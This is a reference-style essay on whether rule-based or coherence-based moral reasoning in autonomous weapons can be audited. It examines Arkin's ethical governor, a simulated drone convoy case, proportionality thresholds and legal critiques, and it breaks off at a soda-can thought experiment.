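# Machine ethics for autonomous weapons: can rule-based or coherence-based moral reasoning be audited?

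## What would it mean to audit a weapon's moral reasoning?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. For example, once a commander switches on a sentry gun, it fires at whatever moves inside a set area. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) also classifies the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, as autonomous weapons. People can watch these systems and may be able to intervene, but the systems react far faster than people do. Many armed drones fall outside the definition because a remote pilot chooses each target. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

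*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026), a report by a Turkish broadcaster, states that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. A United Nations expert group worked on a common description of these weapons from 2024 to 2026. Shortly before the group adopted its text, the chair told delegates that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He added that a weapon still fits the description when people specify only a category of targets and the system selects the objects within it. An auditor would want to examine how the system makes that selection.

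Choosing targets has mostly been easy so far. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes weapons already in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. Shooting down a missile over open sea raises few moral questions. But the ICRC also warns that the limits on where forces may use such weapons, and against what, are loosening. The closer the weapons get to roads and towns, the more their software has to tell apart. Some researchers therefore propose giving autonomous weapons explicit moral reasoning, so that people can check why a weapon fired or held fire.

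### Limits in the design and reasons in the software

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act on moral considerations, which is separate from the ethics of the people who use them. The field is small. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Switzerland's defence department helped fund, found 49 papers that either reported building an ethical machine or described one in enough detail for others to build it.

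The most important distinction for auditing comes from the philosopher James Moor. His 2009 essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts machines by how ethics enters into them. Ethical impact agents have moral effects but no ethics built in, like a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security designed in, like an airliner with an alarm that sounds when the ground is too close, or a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. Explicit ethical agents identify ethical information about a situation, process it and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, which Moor modelled on normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal.

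Suppose engineers want a gun never to hit a village two kilometres to its east. They can fit a mechanical stop so that the barrel cannot turn that way. The gun is then an implicit agent. The village is safe from it, but nothing in the software refers to the village, so an investigator who wants to know why the gun did not fire has to ask the engineers. Alternatively, the engineers can store two propositions, that civilians live in the village and that the gun must not fire on civilians, and have the software derive the decision from them. An investigator can then look for the reason in the machine itself. The mechanical stop is probably more dependable, but the stored propositions provide a record of the reasoning and some protection for villages the engineers never heard of.

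But an agent can be "explicit" in Moor's sense even if no one can find the reason for its decision. He allowed that a robot might acquire its ethical insights through a neural net, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal weights. Someone who inspected those weights would not find a list of principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues interpret the term more narrowly, to mean an agent whose normative premises can be found directly in its programming or reasoning process. The proposal for auditable weapons needs this narrower definition.

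### What the weapon would have to reason about

At a minimum, the reasoning would have to cover the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which consists of the treaties and customs that limit how war may be fought. This law already applies to autonomous weapons, but states have not agreed on special rules for them. A News reported that a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to two more years of work on the question.

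Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by its nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which can become a military objective, but only while it carries soldiers. A weapon with that bus on its target list must recognise the bus and judge whether it is a military objective at that moment. The ICRC wants states to avoid this problem by restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That restriction would also remove much of the need for moral reasoning on board.

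The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, but no treaty sets a numerical ratio for what counts as excessive. An army truck parked against a block of flats is a military objective, but bringing the building down on forty residents to destroy one truck would almost certainly be excessive.

The law also requires precautions in attack, meaning all feasible steps to spare civilians. If the truck is about to drive into open country, and waiting puts the attacker at little disadvantage, the attacker should wait.

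Rules of engagement are orders that set when and how troops may use force in a given mission. During a ceasefire, for example, a commander may tell troops to shoot only if someone shoots at them, even where the law would let them attack enemy soldiers on sight. These orders change from one mission to the next, so a weapon that reasons from them needs new premises each time, and someone has to check that the premises were entered correctly.

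### Two ways to build the reasoning

In rule-based reasoning, people write rules in advance that specify what the weapon must do, may do and must not do. For each proposed action, the software compares the facts it has with the conditions of each rule, and if a prohibition applies, the weapon holds fire. One well-known design puts this check into a separate component, the ethical governor, which can block an attack that the rest of the system has proposed. An auditor hopes to get a list of the rules that applied and the facts that triggered them. Problems arise when two rules conflict, or when a rule contains a word like "excessive" that nobody has turned into a condition a program can test.

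Coherence-based reasoning assumes that a single rule seldom settles a hard case. The designers state everything relevant as propositions, such as "the truck carries ammunition," "families live upstairs," "one ought to spare civilians," "one ought to protect one's own troops," and "the weapon should fire now." Some of these support each other and some conflict, and researchers represent these relations as a coherence graph. The program accepts some propositions and rejects the rest so that the whole fits together as well as possible. The weapon fires if "the weapon should fire now" is among the accepted propositions. The program can handle a clash of principles by rejecting one to keep the others. However, a verdict may depend on every proposition in the graph at once, which makes it hard to explain briefly why the weapon fired.

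Rule-based and coherence-based systems both contain principles written as explicit statements, unlike systems that learn their conduct from examples. Tolmeijer and colleagues, following an older classification, call systems that learn this way "bottom-up".

### An audit asks for more than an explanation

Moor suggested judging an ethical robot by asking it to justify its decisions. He thought comparing its choices with human choices would be less conclusive, because humans disagree so often about ethics. If the robot's justifications were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would be evidence of its competence in that area.

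Auditing a weapon's moral reasoning requires more than a persuasive justification. Persuasiveness depends partly on the audience, and a program can produce an excellent reason for a shot that had some other cause. Soldiers can do the same, which is why armies investigate incidents instead of relying only on the soldier's report. An explanation succeeds if the person who asked for it understands it, while an audit is a check that could show the explanation to be false. The auditor needs the stored inputs, the premises and the steps between them, and must be able to compare all of these with what the weapon did.

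Moor granted that a robot's design and hardware can reveal important things about its competence, but he thought it was better overall to examine the robot at a more general level, as if it had beliefs and desires. That may well be right for judging whether a robot is good at some class of decisions, but to explain why a particular missile hit a particular bus, somebody has to examine its design. Governments have not settled whether to demand this. A United Nations draft of July 2026 required traceability and explainability, but the version that states adopted in September dropped both, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

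### Five audit tests

Comparing such different designs requires fixed criteria. This reference uses five: the reasoning should be readable, faithful, repeatable, contestable and grounded. These criteria are the reference's own and do not come from any treaty or military standard.

Reasoning is *readable* if a person can follow the representation. This depends on the reader, since a logician can follow formulas that mean nothing to a company commander. It also depends on size. A hundred rules in plain words are readable, but a hundred thousand probably are not, even if every line is clear.

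A record is *faithful* if it shows what produced the decision. It may not be faithful if one part of a program makes the decision and another part writes the report, because the report can then be clear but wrong. A faithful record can also be unreadable. A complete printout of a neural net's weights and calculations, for example, would be of no use to a reader.

*Repeatable* means that the same input gives the same output. The input must include everything that could affect the output, such as the sensor data, the time, the software version and the orders in force. A program that breaks ties at random is repeatable only if it stores the random number with the other inputs. A weapon that makes the same mistake every time is still repeatable. Repeatability lets investigators run a decision again and know that they are looking at the same decision.

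Reasoning is *contestable* if an auditor can change one element and trace the effect. For example, an auditor might change the entry "no civilians in the building" to "twelve civilians". The auditor must then be able to see both whether the weapon holds fire and which premise made the difference. The test can also expose a consideration that has no effect on the decision. If the weapon still fires, the auditor learns that adding twelve civilians made no difference, which a log of the original decision might not show.

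Finally, reasoning is *grounded* if the auditor can trace its inputs to evidence about the world. An entry such as "hostile vehicle" should lead back to an image, a radar track or a person's report, with a time and a source. A grounded input can still be false. A blurred photograph, for example, may mislead everyone who relies on it, but the auditor can at least examine it.

None of these tests measures whether the principles are good. A weapon with a rule that permits attacks on ambulances could pass all five. The audit would reveal the rule, but condemning it would be up to people.

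### Before use, during use and after an incident

An audit can take place at three times, and the auditor has different things to work with at each.

Before a weapon is used, auditors can examine its rules or graph and test them on as many invented situations as they like, but they cannot test them on the actual situations the weapon will meet. They can check that the software keeps a link from each input to its evidence, but not whether that evidence will be good when the weapon is used.

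To audit a weapon's moral reasoning during use, an operator would have to read it in time to stop the attack. *Warfare* points out that designers often build autonomous weapons for conditions in which human oversight is impossible or impractical. An operator has no time to read anything while a ship's gun is engaging an incoming missile. There may be time when a drone circles above a road for an hour, and then a short, clear record matters a great deal.

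After an incident, investigators have time and, if the records were kept, the real inputs. A munition that explodes on its target destroys its own record, so the inputs survive only if it transmitted a copy first. Repeatability matters here because a rerun is often the only way to study a decision that took a fraction of a second.

### A good record of a wrong attack

A hypothetical case, based on the ICRC's bus example, shows how much grounding can matter. At 7 a.m. soldiers board a city bus, and an intelligence officer lists it in a target database as a military transport. At noon the soldiers get off and the bus returns to its usual route. At 3 p.m. an autonomous drone recognises the bus, looks it up in the database and fires. Its record reads: the vehicle matches a database entry; the entry's status is "military transport"; zero civilians are expected aboard; the rules of engagement permit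 attacks on military transports in this zone; fire.

The auditor first reads the record, which is worded so that any officer could follow it. The auditor then inspects the program and confirms that the lines in the record are the steps that produced the decision. The software reaches the same result every time it runs on the same data. When the auditor changes the status to "civilian", the drone holds fire, and the record shows which rule stopped it. So far, the record is about as good as anyone could ask for.

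The auditor then tries to find out where "military transport" came from, but can trace it only to a database entry with no time, author or picture. The zero has even less support, because the software inferred it from that status without any sensor data from inside the bus.

A coherence-based weapon would have done no better with the same entry. "The bus carries troops" fits well with "no civilians are aboard" and "the attack is lawful", and a program that looks for the best fit would have accepted all three. If the entry had included the officer's photograph and the time, seven o'clock, the drone might still have fired at three. But the auditor could have seen that the evidence was eight hours old, and a program with a rule against acting on old evidence could have checked its age.

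## How does a rule-based controller decide whether a weapon may fire?

The best-known rule-based design comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which backed it for three years, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes an opinion survey and an artificial "conscience", software that limits a robot's actions according to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Arkin set out the design in a 2007 technical report and then in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009).

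Arkin was convinced that a robot could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers can, though he did not expect it to behave perfectly. Briggs (2010) quotes him on this in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of slides on Arkin's book for a Tufts University course. One reason a robot could behave more ethically is that it has no life to protect. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, while a robot can wait and risk being destroyed.

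Arkin's design centres on an ethical governor, which he named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the software proposes lethal force, the governor allows the proposal, changes it or blocks it.

### Sorting the possible responses

Arkin represents each stimulus as a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" and λ is how certain the robot's perception software is of that class. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot does not respond to that stimulus. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and the software classes a truck as hostile with certainty 0.85, the robot does not respond to the truck.

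The robot's software combines its reactions to everything it detects into one overall response, ρ. It might fly on, circle or drop a bomb. Arkin then defines these sets:

- P contains every overall response the robot could make.
- P_lethal is the part of P that uses lethal force.
- C is the set of constraints, which people derive from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.
- P_l-ethical is the part of P_lethal that satisfies C.
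- P_l-unethical is the rest of P_lethal.

The goal is for the robot never to make a response in P_l-unethical. The permissible responses are therefore all the non-lethal ones plus those in P_l-ethical. If the software proposes a response in P_l-unethical, the governor replaces it with a null response, and the robot continues its mission without firing.

In the wording that Briggs quotes, the definition's constraints cover "all possible discernible situations". This limit to what the robot can discern matters for auditing, because a response can belong to P_l-ethical and still destroy a hospital that the robot's sensors did not detect and its map did not show.

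Arkin also wanted the robot's individual behaviours to produce only ethical proposals, so that the governor would rarely have to intervene. Briggs compares this to not shovelling too much coal into the engine. Arkin called his ideas for designing these behaviours "initial thoughts" that needed more research.

### The condition for permission to fire

Each constraint is either a prohibition, which forbids an attack under stated conditions, or an obligation, which requires one. The governor keeps the law of armed conflict in a long-term store and the rules of engagement for the current mission in a short-term store.

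Arkin's condition for permission to fire has two parts: C_Forbidden must be satisfied and C_Obligate must be true. The wording needs some care, because C_Forbidden counts as satisfied when every prohibition in it comes out *false*. C_Obligate is true when at least one obligation comes out true. In logical notation, for a situation S:

`permission to fire(S) requires: (no c in C_Forbidden is true of S) and (some c in C_Obligate is true of S)`

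The governor reaches this test only if commanders have authorised lethal force, military necessity exists, someone has accepted responsibility and the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. It must then check the harm to civilians.

The demand for an obligation restricts Arkin's robot more than a soldier, who may generally shoot at an enemy tank without an order that names tanks. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argued that permission to attack is inadequate on its own and that the rules for the mission must state what the robot has to attack. Their reason was partly about blame, because if the robot can attack only what a written order tells it to attack, investigators can look for the person who wrote the order.

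### The convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone. The drone flew a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two authorised zones. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs.

In the second zone, the drone found an enemy convoy. There was a regional hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a taxi waiting to the south. The drone's control software proposed an attack because the researchers had set it to do so for every enemy it identified.

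The governor first turned the incoming data into short true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the zone" and "the target is identified". It recomputes these statements whenever the control software sends it a proposal. It then compared them with the prohibitions, including those against attacking outside the mission's boundaries and those protecting cultural property and hospitals. None of the prohibitions ruled out the attack at this stage. The governor then looked for an obligation and found one in the mission's rules: "Enemy convoys must be engaged."

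The program still had to choose a weapon and a release position. For each weapon, it had figures for the chance of destroying the target and for the distances at which the weapon would damage buildings or kill people, and it used these to estimate the harm from each possible release position. Releasing a GBU-12 from one position would have damaged the hospital, so the prohibition ruled that position out. The governor also rejected positions that would have led to damage to the apartment building. It then found one that spared both buildings, although people in the taxi might die, and gave permission to fire from there.

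The hospital and the apartment building both escaped damage, but the hospital was protected by its own prohibition, while the apartment building's residents had only a limit on civilian harm that depends on the target's importance. Arkin's group rated military necessity from 1 to 5 and used a table to set the worst civilian harm allowed at each level: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The convoy was at level 2. If someone had entered a 5, the table would have allowed high harm, and the residents' safety would have depended on the program's search for the least harmful position.

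The order of that search matters morally. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and looks for the release position that does the least harm. If that harm is acceptable, the program stops. It tries a weaker weapon only if the harm is too high or every position breaks a prohibition.

In the group's hypothetical figures, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and can kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire missile has a 20 percent chance and can kill civilians up to 20 feet away. The program found an acceptable position for the bomb, so it did not try the missile, which might have spared the people in the taxi.

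Arkin's group based this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper that uses the same convoy, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues explain that an attacker must deliberately reduce civilian casualties as far as possible and accept the disadvantages of doing so. A program that stops at the first acceptable weapon seems to fall short of that standard. A defender could reply that a missile with a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy is a poor substitute. Even firing all four would destroy it only about 59 percent of the time, if each shot were independent. Both positions are arguable, but an auditor should know that the program's stopping rule already builds in the defender's position.

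### What happens after civilians die

A second component, the ethical adaptor, changes the robot's behaviour after harm has occurred. It can revise the constraints after a mission, and can also take away the robot's permission to use lethal force during a mission.

To do the latter, the adaptor keeps a running number that Arkin calls guilt. Certain events, such as civilian deaths, raise the number by set weights. Once it passes a maximum, the adaptor empties P_l-ethical, a rule Briggs writes as "IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ø". The robot can still fly and watch, but it can no longer respond with lethal force.

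The calculation also includes a scaling factor, which is lower on missions of high military necessity. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each civilian death adds 40 points and the maximum is 100. Three deaths would add 120 points and stop the robot from firing. On a more important mission with a scaling factor of one half, the same deaths would add 60 points, and the robot could keep firing. Whoever sets the factor decides how many civilians may die before the robot loses the use of its weapons, so an auditor would want to know who set it.

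A different risk is that a robot that revises its own constraints could surprise the people who send it out. Arkin and colleagues therefore wanted the system to explain every change to the operator before the next mission, and they ruled out changes through learning during a mission. They also did not recommend neural networks or similar methods for the ethical components, because they wanted people to be able to inspect and correct the rules.

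### Who authorised what

The third component, the responsibility advisor, is a program that a human operator must complete before a mission. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks them. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The advisor shows each obligation in plain text, and the operator must accept them one at a time. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

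In the convoy example, the operator would have accepted, before takeoff, the order to attack enemy convoys. An investigator asking why the drone attacked could find both the order and the person who accepted it. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into a form the machine can use. They admit that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

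An operator can also override the governor. Arkin and colleagues combine the two decisions with an exclusive OR, a logical operation whose result is true when exactly one of its inputs is true:

| Governor | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No override | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Override | Can fire |
| May fire | No override | Can fire |
| May fire | Override | Cannot fire |

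One operator can stop an attack at once, without reading an explanation. To force an attack that the governor has blocked, two authorised people must each send a coded message. The operator must also read an explanation of every prohibition the attack would break and tick each one off. The system then logs the override and notifies higher authorities. In the proposal, these even included international authorities and lawyers inside the US military, in the hope that operators would think hard before using the override. Arkin and colleagues did not generally recommend this kind of override and thought it might be wise to leave it out.

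The governor's power to refuse had some public support. In the project's survey, 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order on ethical grounds. But the typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude toward robots, so the figure may not represent wider opinion.

The exclusive OR is dangerous by itself because "override" means "hold fire" when the governor has given permission and "fire" when it has not. Suppose the governor clears the attack on the convoy and the operator overrides it because a school bus is approaching. If the governor then detects the bus and withdraws its permission while the override is still on, the table gives "can fire". The two-message rule should prevent this, provided the software applies it to every change from "cannot fire" to "can fire", including changes that begin with the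 governor. Separate commands for "stop" and "force" would be safer. If a log recorded only "operator override", an investigator could not tell from it what the operator had wanted.

### What the simulations showed

Arkin's group ran its tests in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. In one test, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The scenario was based on a 2006 event in which the US military decided not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The fighters were inside an authorised zone, and the control software proposed an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and it reported which prohibition had applied.

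The cemetery and convoy cases show that the governor could block an attack entirely or move it to a less harmful position. The rule about landmarks applies to any target *near* one, so the cemetery protected the fighters. For the hospital, the governor ruled out only positions from which the bomb would damage it, so it still allowed an attack on the convoy. Whoever wrote the rules chose this difference, and an auditor can find it by reading them.

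The tests of the responsibility advisor were more modest. An experimenter played an inexperienced user who set up missions based on the cemetery and on a video of a helicopter attack. In the video, the crew killed two men who were planting a bomb, wounded a third, and were then told to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant duties in both cases. The tests could not show whether real operators would read them or act differently if they did. Arkin and colleagues were still running experiments on that question, and they had built only part of the advisor.

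These demonstrations covered selected cases and did not measure how often the system would be right. The researchers invented the weapon figures and the table of acceptable harm. Their most important assumption by far was that the drone could correctly identify its targets. They called this a major assumption and expected technology to make it true eventually. In the simulation, the convoy was in fact an enemy convoy, and the hospital was where the map showed it.

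Arkin told the Army that the project had met all its goals. Its two objectives were to survey opinion on the use of lethal force by autonomous systems and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller. The 2007 report contained more cautious claims about the second objective. Its conclusion, reprinted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), described the work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". *Communications of the ACM* also reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

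### Auditing the convoy log

A useful log of the convoy decision would have to combine the governor's results with the advisor's records. It might look like this:

| Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|
| Target is an enemy convoy | Sensors; certainty above the mission's threshold |
| Target is inside zone two | Drone's position and mission orders |
| No prohibition applies to the target | Stored law and mission rules |
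| "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies | Mission rules |
| Military necessity is 2 | Mission setting |
| Release position rejected: hospital damaged | Map and weapon figures |
| Release position accepted: both buildings spared, possible death in taxi | Map and weapon figures |
| Permission to fire a GBU-12 | Governor |
| Mission accepted by named operator; no override | Responsibility advisor |

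An officer can understand most of the log, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", without training in logic. The number 2 is less clear, because Arkin's group called the military necessity of these targets relatively low in one place and moderate in another. The program uses only the number, but an operator who has to approve it needs to know what it means.

The log's faithfulness depends on which part of a rule it prints. Each constraint in the prototype has a description for people and a logical formula for the program. The program evaluates only the formula, which can differ from the description, as it does in one published example. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula, "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", forbids an attack on any identified target near a landmark. Here the program is stricter than the text, but a careless programmer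 could just as easily make it more lenient. The operator, who accepts the text before the mission, would not notice. The log should therefore include both the formula and the description.

The governor's log can show why the attack was allowed, but not why the control software proposed it. In the simulation the reason was trivial, because the software proposed attacking every enemy. A real drone might have several convoys to choose from, and the log would not show why it picked one over the others.

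The checks on rules and harm involve no random choices, so investigators should be able to repeat the decision if they have all the inputs. They would need the true-or-false statements from that moment, the versions of the rules and the map, the weapon figures, and any override. They would also need the guilt number, because a drone that had killed civilians an hour earlier might hold fire where an otherwise identical drone would attack.

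The log's main strength is that it is *contestable*. If an auditor lowers the military necessity from 2 to 1 and reruns the decision, the table forbids any civilian harm. The bomb's best position is then unacceptable because of the taxi, and the governor has to try a weaker weapon or refuse to fire. The auditor can see that setting military necessity at 2 put the people in the taxi at risk. Removing the hospital from the map would be just as informative, since it would show which positions the prohibition had ruled out. But these experiments need the program and its inputs. A printed log that listed only the accepted position would not even show that the Hellfire was never tried.

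It is much harder to say that the log is *grounded*. The entry "target is identified" reaches the rules only as true or false, without the image or the degree of certainty behind it. A convoy identified with certainty 0.91 therefore looks the same as one identified with certainty 0.99. To judge whether the drone had good reason to attack, an auditor would need a log that also kept the image, the certainty and the threshold.

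The entry about the taxi has a similar problem, because "both buildings spared" does not show whether the people inside were safe. In the group's figures, a GBU-12 damages buildings within 500 feet but can kill civilians within 2,000 feet. An apartment building 600 feet from the explosion would therefore remain standing while its residents were well within the lethal distance. To check whether the residents were safe, an auditor would need the distances and the number of residents the program had assumed.

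## Can the laws of war be written as rules a machine can apply?

In Arkin's simulation, a rule protected the hospital outright, while protection for the people in the taxi depended on a table that set how much civilian harm an attack on the convoy could justify. Rule-based control works only if people can turn enough of the law into conditions a program can test, and some parts are much harder to convert than others.

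### Hospitals and "excessive" harm

"Do not target hospitals" is fairly easy to code. The program needs the hospitals' coordinates and each weapon's damage radius to compare distances. Two officers with the same map will usually get the same answer, and an auditor who doubts the map can send someone to look at the building.

The rule has an exception. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy, though the other side must normally give a warning before attacking it. To apply the exception, a program would have to work out whether armed men at a hospital are using it to launch attacks or guarding it, which the law allows. Programmers can instead leave the exception out. The weapon will then sometimes hold fire when the law would let it attack, but most people could accept that mistake.

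"Excessive" has no comparable shortcut. Programmers could forbid all expected civilian harm, but that would rule out many lawful attacks, and armed forces would probably not accept it. Otherwise they need a number. If H is the expected civilian harm and A is the expected military advantage, the simplest numerical rule forbids an attack when

`H > k × A`

where k is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Suppose the taxi holds four people and each has a 50 percent chance of dying, so H is two expected deaths. Suppose also that planners give the convoy 10 points of military advantage. If k is 0.3 deaths per point, the limit is three deaths and the drone may attack. If k is 0.1, the limit is one death and it may not. No sensor can measure k, so someone has to choose it.

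H and A are difficult too. A 1 percent chance of killing 200 people also comes to two expected deaths, but a commander might reasonably treat it differently from two near-certain deaths. The planners must decide how to count injuries, and whether to count patients who die a week later because the attack cut off a hospital's electricity. To score the convoy, they have to predict what the enemy would have done with it. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Proportionality* explains that the people who act must assess proportionality beforehand, even if a court reviews the attack later.

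Researchers have still built numerical models of proportionality. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents one that weighs civilian harm against military advantage, for use in software that advises people. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human operator and an AI program scoring proportionality together. In that simulation, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so it sometimes falls well below zero. In law, military advantage depends on what the attack would achieve, and the division of authority between the operator and the AI has no obvious bearing on that. An auditor who saw only the score would not notice the problem.

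Another option is to take the thresholds from what armies already do, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) does to test language models on targeting decisions. This gives k a source, but it also makes past practice the standard, so an army that has often accepted heavy civilian losses would have a permissive weapon.

*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War and argues that too much of it can displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires. This is a real risk, but a commander who approves the attack on the convoy without a formula also weighs the taxi's passengers against the convoy, and leaves no record of how much weight each received. With a written k, an auditor can ask who chose 0.3 and rerun the decision with 0.1. The reasoning can then be challenged, but it is still poorly grounded, because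 somebody chose k, possibly without evidence.

### Coding only the clear prohibitions

One response is to leave proportionality to people and code only the prohibitions that need little interpretation. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call the result "minimally-just" autonomy. People choose the target and order the attack. If the weapon then detects an unexpected red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender, it aborts the attack despite the order. Galliott and Scholz contrast this with Arkin's ethical governor, which is meant to reason about everything ethically permissible and so, in their view, has more opportunities to introduce a fatal error.

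Enemy fighters could exploit such a weapon by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz answer that this would be illegal and that checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross could expose the deception. They also specify that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the planners did not expect, so the attack can presumably go ahead if the planners already know that a cross is false.

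Paint could also stop the machine from recognising a real cross. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put marks that looked like wear and tear on stop signs, and an image classifier identified every one as a speed-limit sign. Another group then tested a detector, which has to find the sign in the picture before identifying it, and it recognised every altered sign. Galliott and Scholz found this reassuring but wanted more research. Both experiments date from around 2017 and used traffic signs, so they are weak evidence about whether a machine would recognise the cross on a muddy ambulance from the air.

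An auditor of a minimally just weapon would have a short, readable list of rules, but the weapon's log records reasons only for refusing to attack. If the weapon attacks, the log shows that it detected nothing protected, which doesn't establish that the attack was lawful. The city bus in the earlier example carried no emblem, so this weapon would have destroyed it too, and the auditor would have to ask the people who picked the target why they chose it. The auditor would also need the planners' list of expected protected objects, because adding an object to that list turns the safeguard off.

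### What the text of a rule leaves out

To follow the law, a weapon that selects its own targets must do more than recognize a list of protected emblems. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), of the US Military Academy, examines why the rest of the law is so hard to code. He takes seriously Arkin's hope that robots might break the law less often than soldiers do, but points out that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires, while machines did not yet understand it.

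One difficulty is that legal rules differ in kind. A drone guarding a road might have an order to fire on any vehicle that drives through a barrier, permission to attack enemy fighters anywhere in the valley, and a general duty to spare civilians. The order specifies a condition and an action, much like a line of code. The permission allows the drone to attack but doesn't require it to. The duty specifies no action, so the drone has to work out what it requires when a family's car fails to brake. The rules also get their authority from different places, since a commander can withdraw the order but not the duty. Arkin's governor deals with part of this by storing prohibitions and obligations separately, but people still have to break the general duties down into specific conditions.

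The meanings of words also vary. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. When a ship's gun is tracking an unidentified aircraft, one navy might consider a single radio warning reasonable, while another might expect three warnings and a visual check. Schieman cites research that links everyday use of "reasonable" to social norms and context, and infers that its meaning may differ between communities. Programmers can settle on three warnings, but the program then applies their number, even if the log still describes the precautions as "reasonable".

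The hardest of Schieman's problems is that people rarely apply a rule by itself. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid soldiers to "kill or wound treacherously" members of the enemy nation or army. A programmer who read only that sentence might not guess that lawyers have generally understood it as a ban on assassination. To apply it correctly, a person has to know other rules, past cases and how its interpretation has changed.

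Schieman's battlefield example is a vehicle that is collecting wounded fighters but lacks the red cross, which marks protected medical vehicles under the Geneva Conventions. In counterinsurgency operations, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack such vehicles, partly because fighters also used them to recover weapons and intelligence. A program could detect no emblem, confirm that the rules permit an attack, and fire. But the emblem is meant to spare the wounded, and the vehicle is carrying wounded people. Some lawyers could go further than Schieman and call the attack unlawful, because under treaty law the emblem signals medical protection but does not create it.

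Schieman considers the objection that commanders may care only whether a weapon's actions comply with the law, not whether it reasons from the law. He has some sympathy for this but replies that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks might learn something very close to the ban on targeting civilians, and nobody could be sure it had learned the ban itself. This matters for an audit because a weapon can comply by luck, and a list of lawful attacks does not show which rule, if any, produced them.

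### Ranking the rules

Programmers can handle some conflicts by ranking rules or giving them exceptions. Logicians call a rule *defeasible* if it holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The hospital exception could then go back in:

1. Do not attack a hospital.
2. The weapon may attack a hospital that fighters are firing from. (Defeats rule 1.)
3. Do not attack that hospital until its occupants have had a warning and time to comply. (Defeats rule 2.)

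If the weapon held fire, its log could read "rule 3 defeated rule 2", which an officer can follow without training in logic.

The drawback is that an auditor can no longer rely on any rule by itself. "Do not attack a hospital" looks absolute, but rule 2 makes an exception, and later rules may add more. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs will never conflict, but someone has to check which ones can. The auditor also has to look for exceptions that nobody thought to write.

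The ranking may contain the most important moral judgement. An auditor could easily read a log entry such as "Permission to attack unmarked vehicles outranks protection of the wounded", but could not learn from the log why anyone had accepted that ranking. Schieman also notes that different levels of authority may weigh the same considerations differently, so the auditor needs to know whose ranking the weapon used.

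### A robot and some soda cans

Even a weapon with perfect rules would need the right facts. Briggs makes this point in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with an imaginary robot in a room full of towers built from coloured soda cans. The robot's one ethical rule is not to knock down a tower its operator does not own. The operator owns every tower except the red one.

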